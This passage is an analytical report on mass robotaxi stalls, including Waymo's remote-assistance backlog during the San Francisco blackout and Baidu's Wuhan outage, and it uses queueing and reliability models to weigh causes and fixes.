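The hotline calls are easier to interpret because dispatchers logged them. Dispatchers made 31 calls totaling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call took 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires operators to connect first responders with a human within 30 seconds.

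The city's 911 center received 3,978 calls that day, over 40 percent more than average, and the fire department's calls rose by 58 percent. Most of the calls had nothing to do with robotaxis, but dispatchers on hold with Waymo were unavailable to answer them. According to SFCTA, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the surge in requests from its cars, so the overload that left cars in the road also made it harder for the city to tell the company where they were.

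### Where Waymo and the city disagree

Waymo knows of two times when first responders took a car out of autonomous mode and moved it. The city has records of first responders moving stalled cars in at least four incidents, and believes there were more. The two counts cover slightly different hours, but this alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Waymo's logs should show each time someone took manual control, so Waymo and the city could resolve the difference by comparing times and places.

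Waymo and the city also disagree about when the trouble started. Waymo says it began at about 5 p.m. The city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told supervisors that problems with the fleet began "almost immediately". The blocked fire crew at 2:20 p.m. supports Carroll's account, but one early incident does not prove a surge, since the city had six on an ordinary Saturday. The times of the 31 hotline calls would better show when the trouble started.

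At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana texted the mayor that "all locations are clear" and that Waymo's teams had cleared them before 7 p.m. The city's reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Both can be true, because Mawakana seems to have meant the places the mayor had listed. Mawakana also said that teams were still finding new locations. People may also have reported some cars well after they stopped.

Waymo and the city differ most over the harm to emergency services. At a California Public Utilities Commission conference on January 9, Waymo's lawyer said the company was aware of stops "of short duration" in front of emergency vehicles (transcript, *Prehearing Conference*, 2026). The city later reported the 40-minute ambulance delay. Waymo wrote in its filing that it could not speculate about first responders' experience. The city concedes it can be hard to separate the effects of stranded robotaxis from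 those of the outage. The ambulance would have met dark signals and heavy traffic even without Waymo cars on the road, but the city identified in its log a particular car that stopped it.

San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows, with drills and with data on where and for how long cars stop. Waymo opposes such uniform rules. In a reply reprinted in the union SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), it argues that operators need flexibility and should make the final decisions about their own fleets in an emergency. An operator knows its cars best, but on December 20 other people bore much of the burden of Waymo's delay in suspending service, so the company's incentives differ from the city's.

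So far, the regulator has not imposed such a requirement. San Diego's transit agency cited the blackout when it protested against Waymo's plan to expand in California. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions, then approved the expansion on August 14, 2026. Their ruling, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), leaves it to the DMV to decide whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

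### A queue in which waiting cars stop asking

A small model shows how cars can fill a city's junctions even when they have a rule for dark signals. All of its inputs are assumptions, because Waymo has not published the real ones. Suppose 800 cars are driving in the outage area and 20 agents are available to help them, which is roughly these cars' share of the 70 or so agents Waymo had on duty for its whole fleet. Each agent answers two requests a minute. A moving car reaches a dark signal every two minutes and asks for confirmation at one in five, so it sends one request every ten minutes.

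The agents can answer 20 × 2 = 40 requests a minute. If all 800 cars are moving, they send 800 / 10 = 80 a minute. At that rate, the backlog would grow by 40 a minute for as long as the outage lasted.

But a car waiting at one junction doesn't reach the next, so it sends no new requests. As more cars stop, requests arrive more slowly. The backlog stops growing when 400 cars are standing and the 400 still moving send only 40 requests a minute.

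By Little's law, a general result about queues, the average wait equals the number of cars waiting divided by the rate at which agents release them. With 400 cars waiting and 40 released each minute, the average wait is 10 minutes, including the half minute an agent spends on the request. A typical car alternates between driving for 10 minutes and standing for 10.

In general, let N be the number of cars, C the number of requests the agents can answer per minute, and T the minutes a car drives between requests. When N / T is greater than C,

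cars moving = C × T

cars standing = N − C × T

average wait = N / C − T

If no cars are standing at the start, the number standing after t minutes is 400 × (1 − e^(−t/10)), or about 250 after ten minutes and 380 after half an hour. A car that requests help just over two minutes into the surge already waits two minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage event.

The table changes one input at a time.

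| Assumed conditions | Requests per minute if all cars move | Answers per minute | Cars moving | Cars standing | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 cars, 20 agents, a request every 10 minutes | 80 | 40 | 400 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| A request every 20 minutes | 40 | 40 | Nearly all | Few | Under a minute |
| 40 agents | 80 | 80 | Nearly all | Few | Under a minute |
| 30 agents | 80 | 60 | 600 | 200 | 3.3 minutes |
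| 400 cars | 40 | 40 | Nearly all | Few | Under a minute |
| 1,200 cars | 120 | 40 | 400 | 800 | 20 minutes |

Halving the request rate or doubling the staff makes capacity just equal to demand. Requests that arrive close together still cause short queues, and the backlog would return if the outage spread further.

In the model, the same number of cars are moving whether there are 800 or 1,200 in the area, because once the agents are fully occupied, each extra car adds one standing car and no moving ones. If the operator parked half of its 800 cars, almost 400 would still be moving and hardly any would be blocking a junction.

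This may help explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo suspended its service. Refusing new riders does not reduce the backlog if the cars then drive back to their depots through dark junctions and keep sending requests. In the model, if each car instead parks as soon as an agent releases it, the agents clear all 400 in ten minutes. Waymo wrote that it told its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in waves, which is the better approach according to the model.

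The model's figures are too high for December 20. Between 5 and 5:55 p.m., its agents would answer about 2,200 requests, most after a wait of more than two minutes, whereas Waymo logged 1,593 stoppage events from all causes in eleven hours. The model also assumes that 20 agents were reserved for San Francisco. If all 70 had been able to help, they could have answered 140 requests a minute, enough for the city's 80 and up to 60 from elsewhere. Since a backlog did form, either fewer than 70 agents were available, or requests came more often or took longer to handle than I have assumed.

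### Why ordinary days are a poor guide to staffing

On an ordinary day, requests from different cars are nearly independent, because odd cones in Phoenix don't make a blocked street in Austin any more likely. The blackout produced correlated demand, meaning requests that arrive together because one event affects many cars. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each of n cars sends a request in a given minute with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two cars, the variance of the total is

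n p (1 − p) + n (n − 1) ρ p (1 − p)

If each of 3,000 cars has a 1 percent chance of sending a request in any minute, the average is 30 requests a minute. If the cars are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 5, so a team that can answer 50 requests a minute will rarely fall behind. If ρ is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises to 30, as large as the average.

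The contrast is sharper in a larger fleet. With 20,000 cars, the average is 200 requests a minute. If the cars are independent, the standard deviation is 14, or 7 percent of the average, compared with 18 percent for the smaller fleet. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 200, still as large as the average. As an operator grows, its ordinary demand therefore becomes steadier, and it may conclude that it needs less spare capacity per car, even though a shared event would increase requests by the same proportion as in a smaller fleet.

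Correlated demand is also low on most days, with an occasional enormous surge, so months of smooth operation reveal little about the surges. Waymo's rule had worked during smaller outages before December 20.

Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance told the California Public Utilities Commission that no company could have enough remote operators for such emergencies, because the emergencies come unexpectedly. Gruberg's members compete with Waymo, but the staffing problem is real, since a company that kept twice as many agents on duty all year for a few bad evenings would pay most of them to wait. It can prepare more cheaply by keeping staff on call, parking cars early, or having cars send fewer requests when many of them encounter the same problem.

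A car with its own driver does not have to wait for help from a shared pool of people, where one car's request can delay another's. Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its ride-hailing cars in San Francisco, which have a human in the driver's seat, completed all their rides that day. This suggests that the streets were passable, but it is not evidence that Tesla's software would have managed the dark junctions alone.

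### What caused the backlog

Commentators and the company have offered several explanations, and they lead to different remedies.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, so the problem was not simply that they couldn't recognize one. Power cuts are not unusual, either. "This is not an edge case," Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), adding that California loses power all the time.

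Unfamiliar scenes may still have added to the requests. The sun set just before 5 p.m., about when the surge began, and the outage had presumably put out many street lamps. Traffic was heavy, and police were directing it by hand at some intersections. A ride-hail driver who testified in January also recalled heavy rain. Each condition is familiar on its own, but the combination may have made the software less confident and led cars to request help at a larger share of signals. Waymo says only that its cars recognize inactive signals confidently "in most contexts", and it has not explained in detail why the surge came at 5 p.m. rather than 2 p.m. Figures on how often agents overruled the cars would help show how much unfamiliarity contributed.

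Waymo blames the confirmation rule. The company wrote that it had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. Its lawyer told the CPUC that the protocol was biased toward requesting confirmation. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the company's performance and said the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to proceed without confirmation.

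This explanation is convenient for Waymo, because excessive caution sounds better than a lack of ability. It also fits the evidence well, and Waymo has since changed the rule. But the rule may not have been too cautious when Waymo wrote it. As the fleet grew, each check remained roughly as useful, but it caused more delay in a large outage because the queue was longer.

Lost mobile connections may have stranded some cars, but they can't be the main reason that remote staff had too many requests to answer, because a car without a connection can't send a request. Most of the stopped cars also drove on eventually. Two days after the blackout, before Waymo had explained the backlog, experts told Axios that they suspected a loss of mobile service had cut the cars off from remote staff. Their guess was reasonable, since the outage did affect mobile networks.

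The backlog may have been worse than a shortage of agents alone would produce. In the Stanford post *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suspects that the industry lacks adequate systems for sorting, queuing and assigning requests once they exceed capacity. Smith also noticed in images from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. Fortune quoted a Mission District resident who saw five Waymo cars crowding the junction outside his apartment.

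Suppose five cars stand in a line and an agent answers the request from the one at the back. That car has permission to go but can't move, and by the time the road clears, the scene may have changed enough that it has to request help again. If a quarter of all answers in the model are wasted like this, the agents release only 30 cars a minute. The number of moving cars then falls from 400 to 300, 500 cars stand still, and the average wait rises from 10 minutes to nearly 17. Agents could avoid this by helping the front car first, but Smith points out that this is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

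Koopman, the safety engineer, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He told Fortune that Waymo couldn't deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once, and should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems.

The timeline partly supports this criticism. Waymo kept serving riders for almost an hour after requests surged, and for more than three and a half hours after a car got in the way of firefighters at the substation. Waymo also had a warning from an emergency on June 8, 2025. According to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline that day without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

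In Waymo's defense, its cars mostly handled the outage until about 5 p.m., and PG&E's estimates of when the power would return were too optimistic, as The Voice of San Francisco reported. Suspending service at 2:20 p.m. because of one blocked crew would have stranded riders on a day when parts of the transit system were also down. Suspending it at 5:05 p.m. would have been easier to justify, because by then the company could have seen the surge in its own request data without waiting for the city to call.

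These explanations are compatible, because demand for help is the number of cars in the area, times how often each one meets a dark signal, times the share of those signals at which it requests help. Unfamiliar scenes and a cautious rule both raise that share. Management decides how many cars are on the road and how many agents are available. In the model, halving either the share or the number of cars would have prevented the long waits, so neither the rule nor the late suspension is the sole cause.

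### Which level of novelty the blackout shows

The blackout is mainly an example of fleet-level novelty. The cars' rule for dark signals worked for hours, until too many cars were applying it at once. The total of 1,593 stoppage events is therefore not a count of how often a learned model failed to understand what it saw.

The evidence for this is strong but incomplete. It rests largely on Waymo's own account, and the company has not published the agents' answers, how long the stops lasted or how many requests the cars made. Unfamiliar combinations of darkness, congestion and hand signals probably caused some of the stops. The conclusion would change only if they accounted for a large share of the requests, and in that case we would expect agents to have overruled the cars often.

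The people running the fleet could have foreseen this situation, even though it was new to the cars. Nobody could have listed every strange object a car might meet, but an engineer could have multiplied the number of cars by the expected rate of requests in a citywide power cut and compared the result with the number of agents. SFMTA made a similar point about outages and earthquakes, saying that "we know" they will happen, whatever companies call them.

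## Stalls caused by lost connections, failed servers and empty batteries

During the San Francisco blackout, most of Waymo's cars could apparently still reach the company's remote agents, but there were too few agents to answer promptly. Robotaxis can also stop in large numbers when nothing unusual is happening on the street, because they need a mobile data connection, working company servers and enough charge to get back to a depot. A car that lacks any of these may stop even though its perception and planning work correctly, so the stall is poor evidence of how learned models handle unfamiliar situations.

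A robotaxi can steer and brake without a data connection, but its operator needs one to answer the car's requests, talk to passengers and know where the car is. In a common design for remotely supervised machines, the machine and a server exchange short messages at regular intervals, and the machine begins its fallback if it receives no message within a time limit chosen by engineers. A two-second limit could make the car stop during a brief gap in coverage, but a two-minute limit could let a car going 25 miles per hour travel more than 1,300 meters while nobody could reach it.

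### How one fault can stop a hundred cars

Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single fault that disables many machines at once. Suppose each of 100 cars fails on one day in 1,000, and the failures are independent. The chance that all 100 fail on the same day is

(1/1,000)^100 = 10^−300

The universe is only about 5 × 10^12 days old, so in practice this never happens. Even three or more failures on one day would happen only about once every 18 years.

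Now suppose the cars themselves never fail, but they all depend on one server that fails on one day in 1,000. All 100 cars then stop together about once every 1,000 days, or a little less than three years.

Over 1,000 days, each fleet can expect 100 car failures, but one fleet has them singly, about ten days apart, and the other has them all in one evening. A regulator who looked only at stalls per car per year could not distinguish the fleets, although a city can cope with one stopped car far more easily than with a hundred at once.

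Cars in a real fleet depend on more than one shared service. If they needed ten services to drive, such as maps, dispatch and remote assistance, and each failed independently on one day in 1,000, a failure would stop the whole fleet about once every 100 days.

A backup helps if it fails independently of the original. Two servers that each fail on one day in 1,000 would then both be down on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. But an operator may install the same faulty update on both. Engineers often describe such shared failures with a beta factor, β, the share of failures that hit both servers at once. If p is the chance that one server fails on a given day, the chance of losing both is at least β × p. With β at 10 percent, this is one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, a hundred times as often as if the servers failed independently.

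The cars in a fleet usually run the same driving software, so a defect in a learned model is also a shared cause. But cars on different streets encounter different scenes, so a perception defect would stop them all at once only if something triggered it everywhere, such as a sudden storm or a new software version. A simultaneous stop is therefore very strong evidence of a shared cause, but only moderate evidence that the cause lies outside the driving software.

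### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

The largest mass stall with no known trigger in the street happened in Wuhan, in central China, where Baidu's Apollo Go had its biggest driverless operation in the country. At 8:57 p.m. on a Tuesday, police began receiving reports that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Traffic police and transport officials went to the cars with Apollo Go staff.

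A traffic police officer said in a video that the failure had affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A later article, ifeng Tech's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at 80 to 100 and says the cars stopped on main roads, including the city's second and third ring roads. Police reported no injuries, though online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

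*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody at customer service answered. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

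The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. This suggests that the car could still drive and was waiting for some instruction or connection, since a car with a broken steering motor would not have moved.

Another passenger's car ran jerkily from the start, turned a corner and stopped. A message on its screen said that the driving system was abnormal and that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an agent, who said it was a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). A third passenger said the system cut off repeated SOS calls and that it took more than 20 calls to reach the hotline, ifeng Tech reported.

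If at least one SOS call got through quickly, the public mobile network was probably working in that part of the city. This makes a fault in Baidu's own systems more likely than a general loss of mobile service. However, the emergency calls may have used a different network from the driving system.

Whatever stopped the cars, clearing them was slow. If Apollo Go had ten crews and each needed 15 minutes per car, including travel, clearing a hundred cars would take two and a half hours. A company that relies on remote staff for almost everything has little reason to keep enough crews for such an evening, and a lost connection cuts off remote help just when the most cars need it. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that passing traffic police eventually rescued one rider. An Apollo Go representative told the outlet that they knew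 of no widespread malfunction.

### What is known about the cause in Wuhan

Police said their preliminary finding was "system failure" and that they were still investigating. The phrase could mean a crashed server, a faulty update or a bug in the driving software, so it rules out very little.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's backend than had a driving software failure. Zhu inferred this from how many cars had stopped at once, which is good reasoning but not the result of an investigation. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) said the cause could be either trouble with cloud communication or a weakness in the system's algorithms.

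By July, ifeng Tech was stating as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had lost their connection to the cloud and that this had triggered a minimal-risk stop. Repetition in the press may have made this explanation look better established than it was.

In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu still had not disclosed the specific cause of the Wuhan outage or what it had fixed. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised on April 2 to publish the findings of its investigation. On May 18, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that Apollo Go had met "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale", according to Baidu's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He did not mention the Wuhan outage, and no analyst asked about it. His wording fits a failure of shared systems better than a problem with one car's perception, but it is too vague to confirm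 the cause.

The Wuhan fleet had more than 1,000 cars in late 2024, according to an automatically generated summary on Caixin Global's page. If it was still about that size, only about a tenth of the fleet stalled in traffic, but the failure of a server that every car depended on should have stopped all of them. Many cars may have been parked or charging, the police count may have been too low, or the fault may have hit only one part of the system. Baidu could settle this by publishing how many cars were on the road and when each one stopped.

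The stop times would also help identify the fault. If all the cars stopped within a few seconds, they probably reacted to the loss of a regular signal. If the stops were spread over half an hour, each car may have kept driving until it needed something from the server, such as a new route. If cars needed something every ten minutes on average, about 63 percent would have stopped within ten minutes and 95 percent within half an hour.

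Apollo Go suspended rides across Wuhan on April 1. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) reported on June 26 that residents had last seen one of its cars nearly two months earlier, so the company seems to have brought some back soon after the suspension. Users could order rides again in three districts in August. In November, local authorities said the company was testing on roads in the city's economic development zone to prepare for a phased commercial return, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (虎嗅网, 2026).

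The outage also affected Baidu's competitors. In April, China suspended new robotaxi licenses and barred companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the authorities also told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews. Robotaxi authorizations were back in force by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

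A draft mandatory national standard, completed on June 16, would require the automated driving system to manage with its own onboard software if communication became unstable or remote assistance failed, according to ifeng Tech. This would be a good rule even if the Wuhan stalls turned out to have another cause, since every mobile network fails sometimes. It would not prevent a single fault from affecting many cars at once, but it could let those cars stop at the roadside, where there is room, instead of in traffic lanes.

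### North Beach, August 2023

Cruise had a smaller mass stall in San Francisco three years earlier. Late on Friday, August 11, 2023, about ten of its cars stopped in North Beach, a district of narrow streets. They blocked traffic around Vallejo Street and Grant Avenue for about 15 minutes before driving on. The day before, the California Public Utilities Commission had voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours.

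Cruise said that a large event, the Outside Lands music festival in Golden Gate Park, had strained the wireless network and delayed its connection to the cars. Aaron Peskin, who represented North Beach and was president of the city's Board of Supervisors, was not reassured. An earthquake could disrupt mobile networks much more severely than a festival, and the streets would then have to be clear for emergency crews.

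Cruise's explanation is plausible. The cars recovered without tow trucks, which fits a temporary loss of network capacity and makes flat batteries or broken parts unlikely. But Golden Gate Park is several miles from North Beach, and phones mostly share capacity with other phones near the same mast, so a crowd in the park would not directly take capacity from cars on Vallejo Street. The two areas may have shared equipment deeper in the network, or the Friday-night crowd in North Beach may have added to the load. Network records could show which, but the public had little evidence beyond Cruise's statement.

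The explanation also does not establish why the cars first stopped. The link may have failed, or the cars may have stopped for something in the street, such as a double-parked van or a crowd, and requested help that the slow network could not deliver. Once one car had blocked a narrow street, those behind it had to wait as well. If the first car stopped for something in the street, the driving software caused that stop and the network only prolonged it, so the stall would be some evidence of the software's limits after all.

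### San Francisco, July 4, 2026

After the July 4, 2026, fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, dozens of Waymo cars stood in gridlock, and crews towed away several that had run out of charge, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. One resident reported being stuck in traffic for two hours. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that people saw Waymo cars stopped for up to 20 minutes and that Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to clear them. Both articles draw on local news and videos, and neither gives an exact count of flat batteries.

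The word "dozens" probably covers cars in different situations. Some may only have been queuing behind other vehicles, as human drivers were, which is not a stall. Others may have stood still when they had room to move. The cars with empty batteries clearly did stall, but there were only "several" of them.

A rough calculation suggests that the jam alone did not empty their batteries. If a car has a 90-kilowatt-hour battery, and its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts while it stands still, two hours in traffic would use 6 kilowatt-hours, or about 7 percent of a full charge. Six hours would use 20 percent. Unless the cars used far more power than this, the ones that ran out had probably entered the jam with little charge left.

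An operator can therefore prevent most such stalls without improving its driving software. It can recall cars with low batteries before a big event, or keep them away from places that crowds will be leaving. The date of the fireworks and the likelihood of heavy traffic afterward were both known in advance.

Failures can also cluster when the cars don't depend on a shared machine. Each car has its own battery, but the jam kept all the cars from their chargers at the same time. The 100-car calculation, which assumes independent failures, would badly underestimate the chance of several flat batteries on such a night.

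### Four questions for classifying a stall

Four questions distinguish most of these causes. They are easiest to use in reverse order, because outsiders can sometimes answer the last from police reports and videos but usually need the operator's logs to answer the others.

1. Did the scene differ from the training data?
2. Did the car flag it as unfamiliar or uncertain?
3. Was the link to the operator working?
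4. Did other cars elsewhere stop at the same moment?

If cars in unrelated places stopped at the same time, it makes sense to look for a shared cause before considering whether any one car misinterpreted its surroundings. If they had also lost their connection, a network or server fault is the leading explanation. If only one car stopped and its connection was working, it makes more sense to examine the street in front of it, particularly if the software flagged something there. If the scene was also familiar and the software flagged nothing, that suggests a fault in the vehicle itself, such as a flat battery or a punctured tire.

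The answers for the three cases are uneven:

| Question | Wuhan, 2026 | North Beach, 2023 | July 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the scene differ from training? | No sign of it | Possibly, in a crowded nightlife district | Probably not for heavy traffic as such |
| Did the car flag it? | Unknown; one screen reported a driving-system fault | Unknown | Unknown |
| Was the link up? | Probably not working properly | Slow, according to Cruise | Unknown |
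| Did cars elsewhere stop at the same moment? | Yes, on several main roads | Unknown; about ten stopped close together | Unknown; reports center on the gridlock |
| Most likely cause | Shared fault in the connection or servers | Network trouble, perhaps after an ordinary stop | Traffic, with low charge in several cars |

Wuhan is the clearest case of a shared fault, although nobody has published its exact cause. The cars were spread over a large city, and news reports mention no storm or power cut that could have stopped them all at once. The main alternative to a connection or server failure is a bad update to the driving software, which would also be a shared fault but could involve a learned model. Only Baidu's logs or the promised official findings could rule this out.

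The order of events in North Beach is unclear. If the logs showed that the connection failed before the leading car stopped, Cruise's explanation would be sufficient. If the car had already stopped and requested help, an engineer would also want to know why it needed help. It would also be useful to know whether Cruise's cars in other parts of the city stopped at the same time.

The cause of the July 4 stalls has to be determined separately for each car. Battery readings would show which cars had run out of charge. For the rest, camera recordings would show whether the road ahead was clear, and the request log would show whether the cars were waiting for a remote agent. Large crowds can also slow mobile networks, so some cars may have had the connection trouble that Cruise described in 2023, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

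Like a count of stalls, the test misses cars that keep driving into danger. On the same July 4 weekend, at least two Waymo cars in San Francisco drove over lit fireworks in the road. Popa reports that one of them caught fire, and Trock reports that both did. Burning fireworks are probably rare in any training data, and the software either failed to recognize the danger or classified it as safe to drive over. These incidents are better evidence of how the driving software handles unfamiliar situations than all the stalls from flat batteries that night.

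## What software fixes show about the supply of new situations

When a robotaxi fleet fails in public, its operator usually changes something to prevent a repeat. Whether the change also makes new kinds of failure less likely depends on how narrow it is and how many kinds of situation the cars have yet to encounter.

### What Waymo changed after the blackout

In its January 2026 filing with the CPUC, Waymo described two technical changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces how often they request help. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that cars informed of a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December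 power outage*).

Marking the region makes the cars less cautious and also makes a reading of "dark" more reliable. Suppose the software recognizes every dark signal as dark, but also misreads one lit signal in 1,000 as dark because of glare or a truck in the way. If one signal in 10,000 is out on an ordinary day, a reading of "dark" is right only about 9 percent of the time, so asking a person makes sense. If half the signals in a region have lost power, the same reading is right 99.9 percent of the time. These rates are invented, but they show how asking a person can be useful on most days and add little in a blackout.

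But the check is also meant to verify that the junction is safe to cross, which may matter more in a blackout, when traffic is heavy and police direct it by hand at some junctions. One of the two fleet-wide recalls that Rivers describes from November 2026 concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. No public evidence links that recall to the blackout changes, but a car that crosses dark junctions without requesting a check depends more on its own ability to detect an officer.

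The queue model from the blackout shows how much the changes could help. In that model, 800 moving cars send 80 requests a minute and the agents can answer 40. Suppose marking the region cuts each car's requests by three quarters, so that the whole fleet sends 20 a minute. If staff mark the region ten minutes after the surge begins, about 250 cars are already waiting, and the agents need another 11 minutes to clear them. If staff take an hour, nearly 400 cars are waiting, and clearing them takes about 16 minutes. Most of the alert's benefit therefore comes from getting staff to act sooner.

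Waymo also changed how its staff work. It told city supervisors that it had increased training for its emergency hotline dispatchers and created a form of triage for operational problems, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. It declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Sam Cooper, the incident response manager, said the company now keeps a line of communication open during large events. These changes are less specific to blackouts than the software changes, since a quick answer on the hotline helps a fire crew regardless of why the car stopped.

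Waymo already knew about dark traffic lights before December 2025. After the stormy winter of 2022–23, Waymo (2023) wrote that broken lights at several major San Francisco junctions had helped it improve its driving software. That experience may well have helped the cars cross more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but it did not prepare the company for hundreds of cars requesting confirmation at about the same time.

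### What a more general repair would look like

Koopman, the safety engineer, told Axios after the blackout that it was "a preview of what will happen when there's an earthquake". An earthquake could produce requests about rubble, burst water pipes, crowds in the road and much else. Waymo describes its new alert as counting requests about dead signals. In the model, five kinds of request at 16 a minute each would overload the agents just as 80 a minute about dead signals would, but an alert that counts only one kind might not go off.

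A more general alert would compare the total number of requests from an area, whatever their subject, with the number that agents can answer. When there were too many requests, the operator's system would stop sending cars into the area and have those already there park before the next junction, even if nobody yet knew the cause. Waymo may have something like this internally. It told the CPUC that it has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call, and people can respond to events that no alert was designed to detect.

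Another general measure would let cars share answers. If 400 cars are waiting, four at each junction, and one approval covers all four, agents need to answer only 100 requests. At 40 answers a minute, that takes two and a half minutes instead of ten. The agents would still have to release the cars in a workable order, the difficulty raised in the Stanford CIS post on the blackout.

Sharing answers between cars also spreads mistakes. When the agent in Michigan wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals, the car drove on. If that answer had applied to every car in the line, several might have passed the bus. A shared answer would be safer for a lasting fact, such as a power cut, than for something that can change within seconds, and each car would still have to check for pedestrians and cross traffic.

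An operator could test a general repair with a drill that simulates a surge of requests about something for which nobody has written an alert. Staff wouldn't know the cause in advance, and the operator would measure how long the cars wait and how many block a junction. A drill that simulates another power cut would mostly test whether the December fix works.

### How later disruptions tested the fleet

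There seems to be no public account of a later power cut that tested Waymo's changes on a similar scale, so we know what the company changed but not how its fleet would perform in another citywide blackout. Later disruptions had other causes, so they are a better guide to whether the lessons carried over to other kinds of disruption.

On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes how Waymo had prepared. The company sent an employee to the city's emergency operations center, agreed to restrict where riders could order cars, and had a team that could take manual control of stuck cars. But the center began receiving reports of stalled Waymo cars more than two hours before the show. Tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic to the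 cars that had run out of charge, and clearing those cars took two hours.

The timing fits the earlier suspicion that these cars had little charge left when they entered the jam. The blackout fix doesn't address that problem, because marking a region as dark doesn't recharge a battery. Waymo does seem to have applied the more general lesson of communicating better with the city, but the tow trucks still had to get through the jam.

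One of that evening's incidents would have been very hard to plan for. A passenger, Rose Peterson, told the Times that a man ran into the road at a junction, put a firework in front of the Waymo car and lit it. The car drove over it as it exploded, then stalled at another junction. The man created this situation deliberately, and people can keep inventing new ones as long as driverless cars share the street with them.

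*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a different problem, caused by flooding on November 18. Water spouting from manholes had covered two lanes of Oak Street when a Waymo car stopped in front of it, blocking one of the few lanes still passable. A driver who understood the whole scene would have left the open lane clear, though stopping was much better than driving into deep water, as another Waymo car had done in San Antonio in April.

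Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company cited forecasts of severe rain, unusually high tides and official safety advice. Pausing service is a fairly general fix, because it works for any danger that somebody can forecast, even if the driving software hasn't improved. But it doesn't help with a substation fire, which nobody can forecast, and it leaves riders without a service. It also prevents anyone from finding out how the cars would have coped, so a stormy week without stalls is not evidence of better driving.

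### Estimating how many kinds of event remain unseen

A fleet's records can give an estimate of how often it will meet something new. The method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is surprisingly simple:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all events seen)

Suppose engineers have logged 20 unusual events: seven dark signals, five odd cone layouts, three fallen branches, two officers directing traffic, a sofa, a loose horse and a parade float. Three kinds appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next event will be of a new kind is 3/20, or 15 percent. If engineers took each event out of the log in turn and compared it with the other 19, only those three would have been new.

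The estimate depends on how the engineers define a kind of event. If they treat each of the five cone layouts as its own kind, eight kinds appear only once and the estimate rises to 40 percent. For a driving system, the useful definition groups events that the same fix would solve, but engineers may not know which events belong together until they have tried the fix.

The log is also incomplete. Koopman told the Times that the cars often don't detect that they are in trouble, so they don't request help. Events that the software treats as ordinary may never be logged, so an operator that logs only what its cars flag will probably underestimate the supply of new kinds of situations.

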